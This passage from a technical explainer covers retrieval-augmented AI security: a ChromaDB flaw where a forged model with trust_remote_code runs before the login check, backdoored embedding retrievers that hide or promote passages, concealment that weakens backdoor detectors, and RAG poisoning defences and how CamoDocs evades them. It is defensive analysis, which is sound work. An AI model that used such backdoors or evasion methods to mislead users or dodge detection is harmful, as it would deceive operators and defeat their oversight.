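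According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), the major vector databases don't appear to check where a vector came from when they return it, or to keep a tamper-evident log of later changes, so they give an auditor little help. Operators can sign their vectors, but they have to set this up themselves. Tools that prevent data leaks don't help either, because they scan documents and network traffic and can't interpret the numbers in a vector.

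The intruder could be an insider, an outsider who has broken in, or another customer of the same database. ChromaDB, a popular open-source vector database, lets several customers or departments, called tenants, share a server. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes how any logged-in user of ChromaDB's Python server can read, change or delete another tenant's data. Other software can expose a database too. SecureLayer7 (2026), a security company, found a flaw in the Spring AI framework that let a logged-in attacker wipe an entire vector store with a malformed search filter. The framework's developers fixed it in March 2026.

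### The ChromaDB flaw that needs no login

A more serious flaw in ChromaDB, CVE-2026-45829, lets an attacker take control of the server without a password. Tonglet (2026) described it on 18 May in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, written for the AI security company HiddenLayer, and put ChromaDB's downloads at 13 million a month.

ChromaDB groups its entries into collections. To create a collection, a program sends the server a request that names an embedding model and its settings. The server then downloads the model from Hugging Face. This lets each collection use a model that suits it, but it also lets whoever sends the request decide what the server downloads.

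One of the settings, `trust_remote_code`, tells the model-loading library to download and execute the custom Python code that some models need to run. ChromaDB checks only that each setting has a simple type, such as a number, text or a true-or-false value, so it accepts "true" for this one. The attacker supplies the setting in the request, so an operator can't prevent the attack by leaving it off.

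The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a model on Hugging Face with malicious code among its files.
2. The attacker asks the ChromaDB server to create a collection with that model, sets `trust_remote_code` to true and gives no password.
3. The server downloads the model and runs its code.
4. The server checks the attacker's credentials, finds none and returns an error.

The server checks credentials, but five lines too late in the program to stop an attacker from running commands on the machine. Its responses would show only a failed request.

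The setting that names an embedding model can be dangerous, because loading a model can mean running a program. In this case, the program runs with all the permissions of the database server. The attacker can read the server's files, passwords and access keys. They can also rewrite stored vectors and passages, or change the search software so that it returns any record they choose. The database's access rules don't help, because the attacker controls the software that enforces them.

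Unlike the backdoors in the previous section, this attack uses the model only to deliver ordinary malicious code, so the model needn't produce misleading embeddings, or any embeddings at all. Tonglet recommends scanning model files for such code before loading them, but this scan would not detect altered parameters.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* both rate the flaw 10, the maximum severity score. OSV's *Vulnerability Database* rates it 9.3, which is also critical.

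Tonglet used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for exposed ChromaDB servers, and 73 per cent of those he found ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reports this as the share of servers affected, but the true share is probably lower because the flaw is only in ChromaDB's Python server program. ChromaDB also has a Rust server program, which the official Docker images, ready-made packages for running the software, have used since version 1.0.0, so the 73 per cent includes servers that are safe from this attack. The scan also misses servers on private networks, which an attacker who has already broken into the company could reach.

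Tonglet lists four attempts to contact the developers between February and April 2026. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher had reported the flaw in November 2025, and neither that researcher nor Tonglet received a reply. To fix the flaw, the developers would only have to move the credential check ahead of the model loading and stop passing the client's settings to the loader. Hadrian, another security company, found neither change in version 1.5.9 or in the development code it examined.

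Operators still had no release with a fix to install in October 2026. The newest version was 1.5.9, which pepy.tech's download statistics page, *chromadb*, dates to 5 May, before Tonglet published. Chroma, the company behind the database, says on its download page that it normally releases new versions on Mondays.

Until a fix appears, Tonglet advises operators to use the Rust server, or to let only trusted machines connect to the Python one. Switching to Rust stops the code execution, but HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that a logged-in user who knows the identifier of another tenant's collection can still change or delete its contents. Restricting connections to the Python server still allows a logged-in user with permission to update a collection to make the server load a malicious model, according to HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication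 RCE via update_collection* (2026). Moving the credential check would not stop this user, who has valid credentials.

### How often this happens outside research

Security companies disagree about whether anyone is using such attacks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683* reports that CVE-2026-45829 is being actively exploited, but names no victim and describes no attack. GitLab, OSV and Red Hat don't repeat the claim in their entries on the flaw. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, the chief executive of Zentera Systems, says that most real incidents involve developers' tools and open-source packages, while poisoned vector stores remain mainly a subject of research and conference demonstrations. His view draws on what one company sees, and he warns that a single campaign could change it.

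Confirmed attacks on related AI software have mostly involved theft. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of the public advisory in March 2026. They stole keys and credentials, some of which gave access to connected databases. In August, Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (2026) reported that hackers were stealing credentials through a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models.

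Neither report describes an attacker altering a vector or a stored passage. But an attacker who steals a database password can often write to the database as well as read it, and so could tamper with it without finding another flaw. The Langflow attacks also came so quickly that it is unwise to assume attackers will overlook an unpatched ChromaDB server.

Few operators could detect tampering with a vector database, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it isn't happening. If the accounts-payable assistant paid the wrong company because someone had edited a database entry, investigators would probably start with the invoice, the supplier's file and the employee who made the request. They would find nothing wrong with any of them, and without a log of changes to the database they might never discover the edit.

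## Verifying the embedding model and the stored vectors

To detect tampering, an operator can record in advance what the model file and each stored vector should contain. The simplest record is a digest, a short string computed from every byte of a file. SHA-256 is the usual method, and nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. If the operator stores the digest of a trusted embedding model, the software can recompute the digest each time it loads the model and reject the file if the two don't match.

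Comparing digests exposes an alteration to the model however small it is. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made Phi-2, a small language model, output a chosen marker when a trigger appeared. The attack changed roughly 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002 per cent) and took 332 seconds. On eight reference prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

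To verify a model file, the operator needs a digest of the untampered version. Tanveer points out that a digest's usefulness depends on where it came from. An attacker who uploads a tampered model can publish its digest on the same page, and the file will match that digest.

### Fixing the version and refusing its code

A program that requests a model by name usually receives the newest version. Version pinning means requesting one exact revision every time, which keeps out any tampered update an attacker uploads later. Pinning has little downside for embedding models because operators rarely want automatic updates. Embeddings from two different models aren't comparable, so switching models usually requires embedding the whole knowledge base again. An operator who uses a provider's embedding service never sees the model file and can only request a named version and trust the provider to supply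 it.

The digest should cover every file that comes with the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) backdoored eighteen language models by adding fewer than ten lines to the chat template, a small program that formats a conversation before it reaches the model. They did not change the models' parameters. When the backdoor's trigger appeared, factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent on average, and the altered packages passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

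An embedding model comes with a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Some models also have settings that add fixed words to each query. Changing the tokenizer or these settings can alter the embeddings without changing the parameter file's digest.

Operators can also refuse to run any code that comes with a model by turning off options such as `trust_remote_code` and choosing a file format that stores only numbers. Some older formats can run code when opened. The server has to enforce the refusal itself, because the ChromaDB flaw CVE-2026-45829 arose from letting the requester turn the option on. Refusing code doesn't stop a retriever backdoor, which is stored in the model's parameters.

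### What a publisher's signature adds

To sign a model, the publisher computes the file's digest and processes it with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. An operator can therefore download the file from anywhere and still know who issued it. Tanveer names Sigstore, an open system for signing software, as one way to sign models.

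The issuer is often someone other than the laboratory whose name the operator recognises. Fogel and colleagues note that language model developers typically release full-size versions, and that volunteers produce most of the compressed versions people run. The same applies to the many adapted and compressed versions of popular embedding models. A volunteer's signature on an adapted model identifies the volunteer, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover the changes.

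A signature from a trusted publisher doesn't show that the model behaves well. The publisher may have trained it on poisoned data, or an intruder may have altered it before the publisher signed it. In the accounts-payable case, these checks would stop an attacker who swapped the embedding model during an update, unless the attacker could also change the stored digest or use the signing key. They wouldn't stop an attacker who published the model that the company chose.

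### Signing each vector

A digest of the model file doesn't protect the vectors the model produced. *VectorSmuggle* proposes VectorPin, a scheme in which the embedding service signs a small record for every vector before storing it. The record contains a digest of the source text, a digest of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time. It can also contain a digest of the model file, which would help an operator find every vector that a bad model produced.

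To check an entry, a program recomputes the digests and compares them with the signed record. It reports separately whether the signature, the vector, the text or the model's name is wrong. The table shows what a full check would find after different kinds of tampering.

| What an intruder does in the database | Result of a full check |
|---|---|
| Replaces a vector | Fails, because the vector doesn't match its digest |
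| Replaces the text | Fails, because the text doesn't match its digest |
| Adds a new entry | Fails, because the intruder has no signing key |
| Changes the source label or the access rules | Passes, unless the operator included them in the signed record |
| Copies a whole entry over another, signature included | Passes, unless the signed record identifies the entry it belongs to |
| Deletes an entry | Finds nothing, because no entry remains to check |

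VectorPin has fields for entry, collection and tenant identifiers, but they are optional in the version that *VectorSmuggle* describes. That version also allows a quicker check of the signature alone, which would miss a replaced vector if the old signed record was still attached to it. A retrieval service therefore needs to supply the text and the vector for every check. This is difficult with databases that keep only a compressed approximation of each vector, because the approximation won't match the digest of the original.

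*VectorSmuggle* recommends excluding an entry that fails the check from searches until the operator re-embeds the source document. For the accounts-payable assistant, this could cause the error it is meant to prevent. If an intruder damages the record of Orrin Paper Ltd and the system silently excludes it, the nearest remaining record is that of Orrin Paper Services Ltd. A failed check should therefore also stop the payment.

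A signature offers much less protection if the vector was already bad when the service signed it. An attacker who controls the embedding service can have any vector signed. Even an uncompromised service will embed and sign false details if, for example, someone has already changed a supplier's bank details in the source document. *VectorSmuggle* acknowledges both limits and recommends separate signed records for the earlier steps, from fetching a document to embedding it.

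VectorPin also signs only stored vectors, not queries, so it wouldn't stop the original attack on the accounts-payable assistant, because that attack leaves every stored vector correct. Compromised database software could also pass the check by returning a genuine, correctly signed record that isn't the nearest match.

VectorPin uses standard cryptography, but ThirdKey's *VectorPin* page labels the software "alpha", and the documentation for its Rust implementation describes a second version of the record format that is incompatible with the first.

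### Test queries with known answers

Signatures can't show how a model behaves, so the operator has to test it by running it. The operator can, for example, keep a fixed set of queries with known correct results and run them whenever the model, the database or the ingestion program changes. Testing the live system can also expose a deleted record or a replaced vector.

The difficulty is that the test has to include the trigger. If a trigger appears in a share p of ordinary queries, the probability that n randomly chosen queries include it at least once is:

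P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in 0.1 per cent of queries, the chance that at least one of 1,000 test queries contains it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 queries. As a rule of thumb, the number of queries needed for a 95 per cent chance is 3 divided by p, where p is the fraction of queries that contain the trigger.

| Share of queries containing the trigger | Chance that 1,000 random queries include it | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
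|---|---|---|
| 3% | Nearly 100% | About 100 |
| 0.8% | Nearly 100% | About 370 |
| 0.1% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | About 30,000 |

The top two rows correspond to the trigger word "author" in the MuSiQue and TriviaQA question datasets, according to Xu, Hua and Xiao. Even a modest test set would probably include a trigger that common, but the average score would still hide its effect. Someone has to check each query that the previous model got right and the new one gets wrong.

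The accounts-payable assistant is easier to test than a general search system because the company has a list of its suppliers. If there are 2,000, the operator can run one query for each name, and a program can compare the supplier number on each returned record with the number in the finance system. This test would catch the attack on Orrin Paper. An attacker who expected it might make the backdoor trigger only when the supplier's name appears with some other feature of a real request, so the test queries should copy the assistant's actual searches. The operator should also keep some of the test queries private, because an attacker who knows them can train the model to behave correctly on them.

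### Comparing two retrievers

The operator can also send each live query to a second retriever and compare the results. They don't have to guess the trigger, because the comparison also runs on any query that contains it.

A common measure of agreement between two sets of results, A and B, is the number of passages they share divided by the number of different passages in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

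If each retriever returns five passages and three appear in both lists, the lists contain seven different passages and J is 3/7, or 0.43. Two uncompromised retrievers can easily differ this much, so a low score by itself isn't evidence of tampering. For the accounts-payable assistant, it makes more sense to check only whether both retrievers rank the same supplier's record first.

The second retriever has to be independent of the first. Two models adapted from the same tampered original could share its backdoor, and two models that search the same altered database could return the same false text. A keyword search avoids the first problem because it uses no embedding model. But it wouldn't separate these two suppliers well, because the name "Orrin Paper Services Ltd" contains every word of "Orrin Paper Ltd". It might put either record first, so the operator would also need to treat a narrow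 gap between the top two results as a warning.

Xu, Hua and Xiao tested other detectors but not this comparison. An operator would have to measure how often it raises false alarms on the company's own queries.

### Detectors that look for signs of a backdoor

Researchers have designed several methods for finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger, mostly for classifiers. Xu, Hua and Xiao adapted seven of them to retrievers. Each adapted method gives every query a suspicion score.

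Two of the methods look for outliers among the query embeddings. Activation clustering divides the embeddings into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and gives high scores to queries far from the average along it. Both rely on the trigger moving embeddings in a way that ordinary words don't.

Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO try to reconstruct the trigger. They search for an artificial word that moves the suspect model's embeddings a long way but has less effect on a clean model, then score each query by how closely any of its words resembles the artificial one. Both methods therefore require a clean model. In these tests, they shared most of their code, so their similar results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

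The other three methods perturb the query. Top-k instability inserts harmless words such as "please" and measures how much the list of retrieved passages changes, while RAP measures how far the embedding moves. STRIP joins the first half of one question to the second half of others and measures how varied the results are. If a trigger keeps pulling in the same passage, the results will vary less than usual.

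Xu, Hua and Xiao judged each detector by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen query with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Suppose two triggered queries score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The triggered query scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 83 per cent. Random guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

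The test set contained 1,000 MuSiQue questions, of which 30 contained the trigger "author". Separation is measured as the average distance of the AUROC from 50, so 0 means chance and 50 means perfect separation. After the attacker applied the concealment step to the attack that hides evidence, the separation achieved by spectral signatures fell from 46.53 to 29.26 points, while the attack remained about as damaging.

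| Detector | Hides evidence: before | After concealment | Promotes one document: before | After concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 41.22 | 23.83 | 35.29 | 30.61 |
| Spectral signatures | 46.53 | 29.26 | 40.39 | 26.22 |
| Neural Cleanse | 38.23 | 19.40 | 24.98 | 11.96 |
| PICCOLO | 39.99 | 21.64 | 26.72 | 11.01 |
| Top-k instability | 44.63 | 14.66 | 33.95 | 29.26 |
| RAP | 11.35 | 10.91 | 6.33 | 8.05 |
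| STRIP | 20.59 | 16.08 | 22.31 | 20.14 |

These figures overstate how useful the detectors would be in practice. The measure counts unusually high and unusually low scores for triggered queries equally, but an operator who doesn't know which queries are triggered can't tell which end of the scale to investigate. For the concealed attack that promotes one document, activation clustering had an average AUROC of 46.54 per cent, close to chance. Its separation was still 30.61 points because triggered queries scored high in some runs and low in others.

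A detector that works in one setting can also fail in another. The spectral signatures method gave the best separation in the table before concealment, but it found none of the insecure code that Li and colleagues planted in their knowledge base. Activation clustering found 55 to 75 per cent of it. A third tool, KillBadCode, which looks for unusual words in code, removed 55 to 70 per cent, but by accident, since it never identified the attackers' variable names and flagged the same harmless words when the knowledge base was clean.

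Outlier detection on stored vectors has a similar weakness. *VectorSmuggle* reports that two standard detectors had an AUROC of 50 to 51 per cent at best against small rotations of the vectors, across four open embedding models. An attacker who knew how one of the detectors worked could make altered vectors score as more normal than genuine ones. The paper covers attackers who hide data in vectors, but the overwritten vector in the Orrin Paper example would be just as hard to spot, because it lies exactly where an ordinary query does.

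Scanning a whole model before installing it is also difficult. Tanveer built a scanner for language models and tried it on 22 of them during development. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so an operator who rejected every model with either label would have rejected all 22.

### Why most alerts would be false

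Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose the accounts-payable system handles 100,000 queries, of which 100 contain a trigger. A detector catches 90 per cent of the triggered queries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

- True alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alerts: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995
- Share of alerts that are true: 90 / 5,085 = 1.8 per cent

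Staff would have to investigate about 56 alerts to find one real attack, and they would probably stop taking the alerts seriously long before then. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09 per cent for half the alerts to be real.

The assumed detector is also better than those in the table. If the scores of triggered and clean queries follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90 per cent of triggered queries with 5 per cent false alarms requires an AUROC of about 98 per cent. A separation of 29.26 points corresponds to an AUROC of 79 per cent at best. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 31 per cent of triggered queries at the same false-alarm rate.

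The operator can raise the share of alerts that are real by checking only some queries, such as those that lead to a payment. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 queries lead to a payment and all 100 triggered queries are among them, the original detector produces 90 true alerts and 95 false ones. Nearly half the alerts are then real, and a person could reasonably review all 185.

### Trying to repair a suspect model

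An operator who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it with more training. Xu, Hua and Xiao tested two common methods on the E5 retriever with the "author" trigger. Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on 27,500 trusted examples. Pruning sets the smallest 30 per cent of eligible parameters to zero, in case the backdoor depends on them, and then applies the same fine-tuning.

Neither method worked. Before repair, the trigger lowered F1 on HotpotQA by 28.4 points. After repair, the gap between questions with and without the trigger was still 28.64 to 30.05 points on HotpotQA and 23.12 to 24.10 on TriviaQA. These are the most favourable results for the defender, because the researchers chose the version of each repaired model that did best on triggered questions. Training longer, for up to 30 passes through the examples, brought no consistent improvement.

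More training on clean examples does little to correct a backdoored model, probably because the model already handles those examples well. Discarding the model is safer than repairing it. The operator then has to choose another model, run the same checks on it and re-embed the knowledge base from the source documents.

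## Checking retrieved passages before the language model uses them

If a tampered embedding model passes every test, the operator can still inspect the passages it selects before the language model reads them. Researchers designed most of these checks to catch planted documents, usually assuming that the retriever works properly and that most of the passages it returns are genuine.

### Filters for odd or suspiciously similar passages

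The simplest filter discards passages with high perplexity. It removes gibberish but misses fluent false text. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities of clean and malicious passages overlapped considerably.

Their own defence, also called TrustRAG, checks how similar the passages are to one another. An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually writes them in the same way and aims them at the same query, so their embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG has two stages:

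1. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, divides the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings, and TrustRAG discards a group that is suspiciously tight. It also measures how much wording the passages share, so that it doesn't throw out genuine passages grouped with a single planted one.
2. The language model writes down what it already knows about the question. It then compares this with the remaining passages, drops conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

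Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. With one planted passage per question, an undefended system gave the attacker's answer 73 per cent of the time. The first stage alone reduced this only to 50 per cent, because a single passage doesn't form a cluster. Both stages together reduced it to 9 per cent. At the highest level of poisoning tested, the rate fell from 98 to 2 per cent. TrustRAG calls the language model three times instead of once and takes about twice as long.

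However, Llama answered 70 per cent of these questions correctly with no retrieval, so the second stage could often rely on the model's memory. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional material that a model can't have memorised. Even with no attack, TrustRAG removed 91 per cent of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 per cent. The model scored 3.3 per cent with no passages. Adjusting the clustering threshold never raised accuracy above 12.6 per cent.

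The accounts-payable assistant resembles the NeoQA test because no language model has memorised Orrin Paper's bank details. Supplier records also follow a standard form, so a filter that treats similar passages as suspect might discard genuine ones.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters documents earlier, before the system selects the top-k. It groups the documents in the whole knowledge base and removes those that lie too close to the centre of their group. A second filter examines the documents' meaning, and a later step removes passages that still conflict. Even a tampered retriever can't return documents that have been removed from the knowledge base, but it can still return a genuine document for the wrong query.

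### Answering from each passage separately

When a language model reads several passages together, one malicious passage can change how it treats the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately, so that a planted passage can corrupt only one of the answers.

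A program has to combine these answers, which may express the same fact in different words. In one version of RobustRAG, the program extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Repeating a false claim within one passage doesn't help the attacker, because each answer can add only one to a keyword's count.

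A second version suits longer text. At each step, the program adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. If the highest total isn't far enough above the second highest, the program uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

Unlike TrustRAG, RobustRAG comes with a mathematical guarantee for some questions. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question on which each passage casts one vote. If an attacker plants k′ passages among the k retrieved, they push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones and leave k − k′. Suppose v₁ of the remaining passages support the leading answer and v₂ support the runner-up. The attacker can't change the result if:

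v₁ − v₂ > k′

If two of five retrieved passages are planted and the three genuine ones all support the correct answer, that answer wins by three votes to two. If one of the genuine passages is irrelevant, the attacker can force a tie at two votes each. With three planted passages, the attacker wins by three votes to two.

For the keyword version, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive, generate a response for each set and take the worst answer. If that answer is correct, no planted text can change the result, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

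On RealtimeQA, a question-answering dataset, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for an undefended system. RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer for 38 per cent of questions. The evaluation focused on small attacks, such as one malicious passage among ten. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

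Zhou and colleagues, who were comparing RobustRAG with their own defence, measured larger slowdowns and accuracy losses. RobustRAG called the language model 11 times per question and took 11 to 12 times as long as an undefended system. With GPT-4o and no attack, it reduced accuracy from 82 to 54 per cent on HotpotQA. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, which RobustRAG separates. But accuracy also fell from 76 to 45 per cent on Natural Questions, where separating passages matters less, so separation probably doesn't fully explain the losses.

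Xiang and colleagues state that the defence can work only if useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. They expect few malicious passages in web search because "the retriever (i.e., the search engine) is trusted". The accounts-payable assistant fails this condition even with an uncompromised retriever. The company has only one record of Orrin Paper's bank account, so a single forged record would create a tie.

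### Weighting passages by reliability

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also looks for a consistent majority, but uses the search ranking as a measure of reliability. It first checks every pair of retrieved passages for contradictions. According to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), *ReliabilityRAG* does this with natural language inference, a technique for judging whether one text contradicts another.

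ReliabilityRAG then finds the largest set of passages in which no two contradict each other, known in graph theory as a maximum independent set. If several sets tie for largest, it uses the passages' ranking to choose between them. In the paper's example with five passages, the first, second and third form one such set, and the first, second and fifth form another. ReliabilityRAG chooses the set with the third passage because that passage ranks above the fifth.

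The number of pairs grows from 10 for five passages to 190 for twenty. *ReliabilityRAG* treats an exact search for the largest set as practical up to about twenty passages. For longer lists it uses samples, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Using the ranking is reasonable if the retriever is good at putting reliable pages first, but an attacker who controls the retriever can rank pages however they want. Xiang and colleagues ignore rankings and timestamps because attackers can manipulate both.

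An operator could instead weight passages by who wrote them. Tran and colleagues describe one such method, RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in its retrieval score. This would help against a forged letter from a supplier if the source label was genuine. It wouldn't help against the attack on Orrin Paper, because finance staff entered both companies' records. Checking for contradictions wouldn't help either, since records for two companies can list different bank accounts and both be correct.

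### How the defences fared in tests

The poisoning benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues compares seven defences. The table shows the defences' results on the original Natural Questions dataset against two attacks, PoisonedRAG without access to the embedding model and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG.

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG: attacker's answer | PoisonedRAG: correct | CorruptRAG: attacker's answer | CorruptRAG: correct |
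|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | Discards unnatural text | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Norm filter | Discards passages with unusually long embeddings | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the passages support its answer | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
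| AstuteRAG | Compares the passages with one the model writes from memory | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from passages separately | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters, then compares with the model's memory | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

The perplexity and norm filters had almost no effect. The norm filter had few unusually long embeddings to detect, because the benchmark ranks passages by cosine similarity, which gives an attacker no reason to lengthen an embedding. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did much better against attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer, reducing the success rate of one from 87 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

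One of the 13 attacks, Phantom, had no success against the undefended system, which got 99 per cent of the answers right. The results for Phantom therefore give a rough idea of how much each defence lowers accuracy when it isn't needed. Accuracy fell to 84 per cent with RobustRAG, 82 per cent with TrustRAG and 69 per cent with paraphrasing.

TrustRAG was clearly the best of the seven defences at stopping false answers. Its accuracy stayed between 68 and 72 per cent under all seven attacks that promote a false answer, as we would expect if it answered mostly from the model's memory. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on private documents.

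These attacks either predate TrustRAG or were not designed to account for it. Jung and colleagues designed CamoDocs with such filters in mind and tested it on HotpotQA with two current small models. The figures are the share of questions for which the models gave the attacker's answer.

| Defence and attack | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG against PoisonedRAG | 5.6% | 3.7% |
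| TrustRAG against CamoDocs | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| RobustRAG against CamoDocs | 61.3% | 56.2% |

RobustRAG did badly against both attacks because they planted enough passages to break its majority condition. CamoDocs weakened TrustRAG mainly by spreading out the embeddings of the planted passages. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, this step raised the attack's success rate against TrustRAG from 11.5 to 28.7 per cent. TrustRAG still stopped most attempts, but an attacker who knew the pattern it relied on could remove much of it. In their survey, Xu and colleagues identify this as a wider problem, because many filters assume that planted text stands out, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the collection.

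### When most of the passages are bad

In the tests so far, the attacker planted documents and a working retriever ranked them. A tampered retriever can fill the results with the attacker's passages. The retriever that Liu and colleagues edited placed an average of 4.93 planted passages in the top five on Natural Questions. A majority vote over five passages can tolerate two bad ones, but with almost no genuine passages left, it would choose the attacker's answer, and the near-unanimous result would make that answer look well supported.

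Retrieving more passages doesn't solve this. Even with untampered retrievers, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions dataset worked about equally well however many passages were retrieved, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. An attacker who has tampered with the retriever can choose the extra passages too.

A clustering filter may also depend on the component it is meant to check. According to Zhou and colleagues, TrustRAG clusters passages using embeddings from the retriever's own passage encoder. An attacker who has altered that encoder could train it to place the planted passages far apart. The operator can avoid this by using a separate embedding model for the filter. But if the filter then correctly discards all five passages, the language model has to answer from what it learned in training or decline to answer.

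These filters have even less to detect in the attack on Orrin Paper, because it returns one genuine record and no planted cluster. A strict relevance check might reject the record because of the extra word in the name, but the record does contain a supplier's bank details, the type of information requested.

Filters can't restore evidence that the retriever has hidden. To train their evidence-hiding backdoor, Xu, Hua and Xiao took passages that the original retriever scored lowest and taught the altered one to rank them above the supporting documents. A relevance filter could remove these useless passages, and with RobustRAG the model would probably answer "I don't know" to most of them. The assistant could then stop and ask a person, which is much safer than guessing. But if the retriever hides only one notice, such as a warning about a supplier, nothing would prompt the assistant to stop.

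These conclusions are inferred from how the filters work, because their tests didn't include a tampered retriever. The four types of attack that Zhou and colleagues used all plant text in the knowledge base, and so does CamoDocs.

### Adding a second search

An operator can recover hidden evidence by running a second search without the suspect embedding model. The usual choice is a keyword search such as BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The operator should build the keyword index from the source documents, because an index built from the vector database would copy any false text stored there.

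A keyword search may put the two Orrin Paper records in the wrong order, but it would probably return both, so the language model could compare the names.

Merging the two lists and taking a vote would waste this advantage. If the tampered retriever returns five bad passages and the keyword search returns one correct record and four irrelevant ones, the correct record is outvoted five to one. It is better to count each search as one source, however many passages it returns. If the two sources point to different suppliers, the assistant should stop. The disagreement doesn't show which search is right, so a person or another record has to settle it.

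The experimental evidence for a second search is indirect. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations of retrieval systems on 100 pairs of similar questions. Adding a second database with the same documents lowered the attack's success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, while poisoning both databases raised it by about 6. A clean second database can therefore help a little, but none of the embedding models in these tests had been tampered with, so the result is more relevant to a poisoned database than to a retriever backdoor.

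In the same experiments, keyword search was the easiest of the three search methods to fool with planted text. Attack success was about 7 points lower with an embedding model and 14 points lower with a search that follows links between related documents. The planted passages began by repeating the question, which particularly suits keyword search, so other attacks might produce a smaller gap. Replacing the embedding model with keyword search would protect against a retriever backdoor but increase the risk from forged documents. Running both and comparing their results would force an attacker to fool two different kinds of search.

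Zhang, Xin and colleagues suggest combining several measures of similarity as a future defence, but don't test it. Tran and colleagues' review of defences doesn't include using a second retriever to check the first. How well such checks work against a tampered embedding model is therefore still an open question.

### Confirming facts in a system of record

Some facts are too important to take from a search result and are better looked up in a system of record, the database that an organisation treats as authoritative for them. For supplier bank accounts, this is usually the finance system, where each supplier has a unique number. Looking up a supplier by its number either finds the exact entry or fails, so it can't return the nearest match.

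The check has to start from information that didn't come from the retriever. The software should take invoice 4471, find the purchase order the company issued for those goods, and use the supplier number on the order to look up Orrin Paper Ltd's entry and bank account. If the retrieved record shows a different account, the software has found the error without having to work out its cause. Checking only that the retrieved account belongs to an approved supplier isn't enough, because Orrin Paper Services Ltd is approved.

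An exact lookup would be a better way for the assistant to find bank details, such as an account number, than searching by meaning. Searching by meaning is useful for questions such as whether a supplier has complained about late payments, where the answer could be anywhere in a pile of letters.

Tran and colleagues don't list this check among their defences either, and none of the experiments described here tests it. The case for it is that an exact lookup doesn't use the embedding model, the vector database or the ranking, so tampering with any of them can't change the result. The check gives no protection if someone has already changed the bank details in the finance system, or if an intruder's stolen credentials work for both systems.

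The exact lookup also covers only facts that the organisation keeps in structured form. If the warning that a supplier is under investigation exists only as a memo in the knowledge base, a tampered retriever can still hide it. The company could record the warning as a payment block on the supplier's entry in the finance system, where the exact lookup would find it every time.

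## Least privilege for the retrieval service and the model's tools

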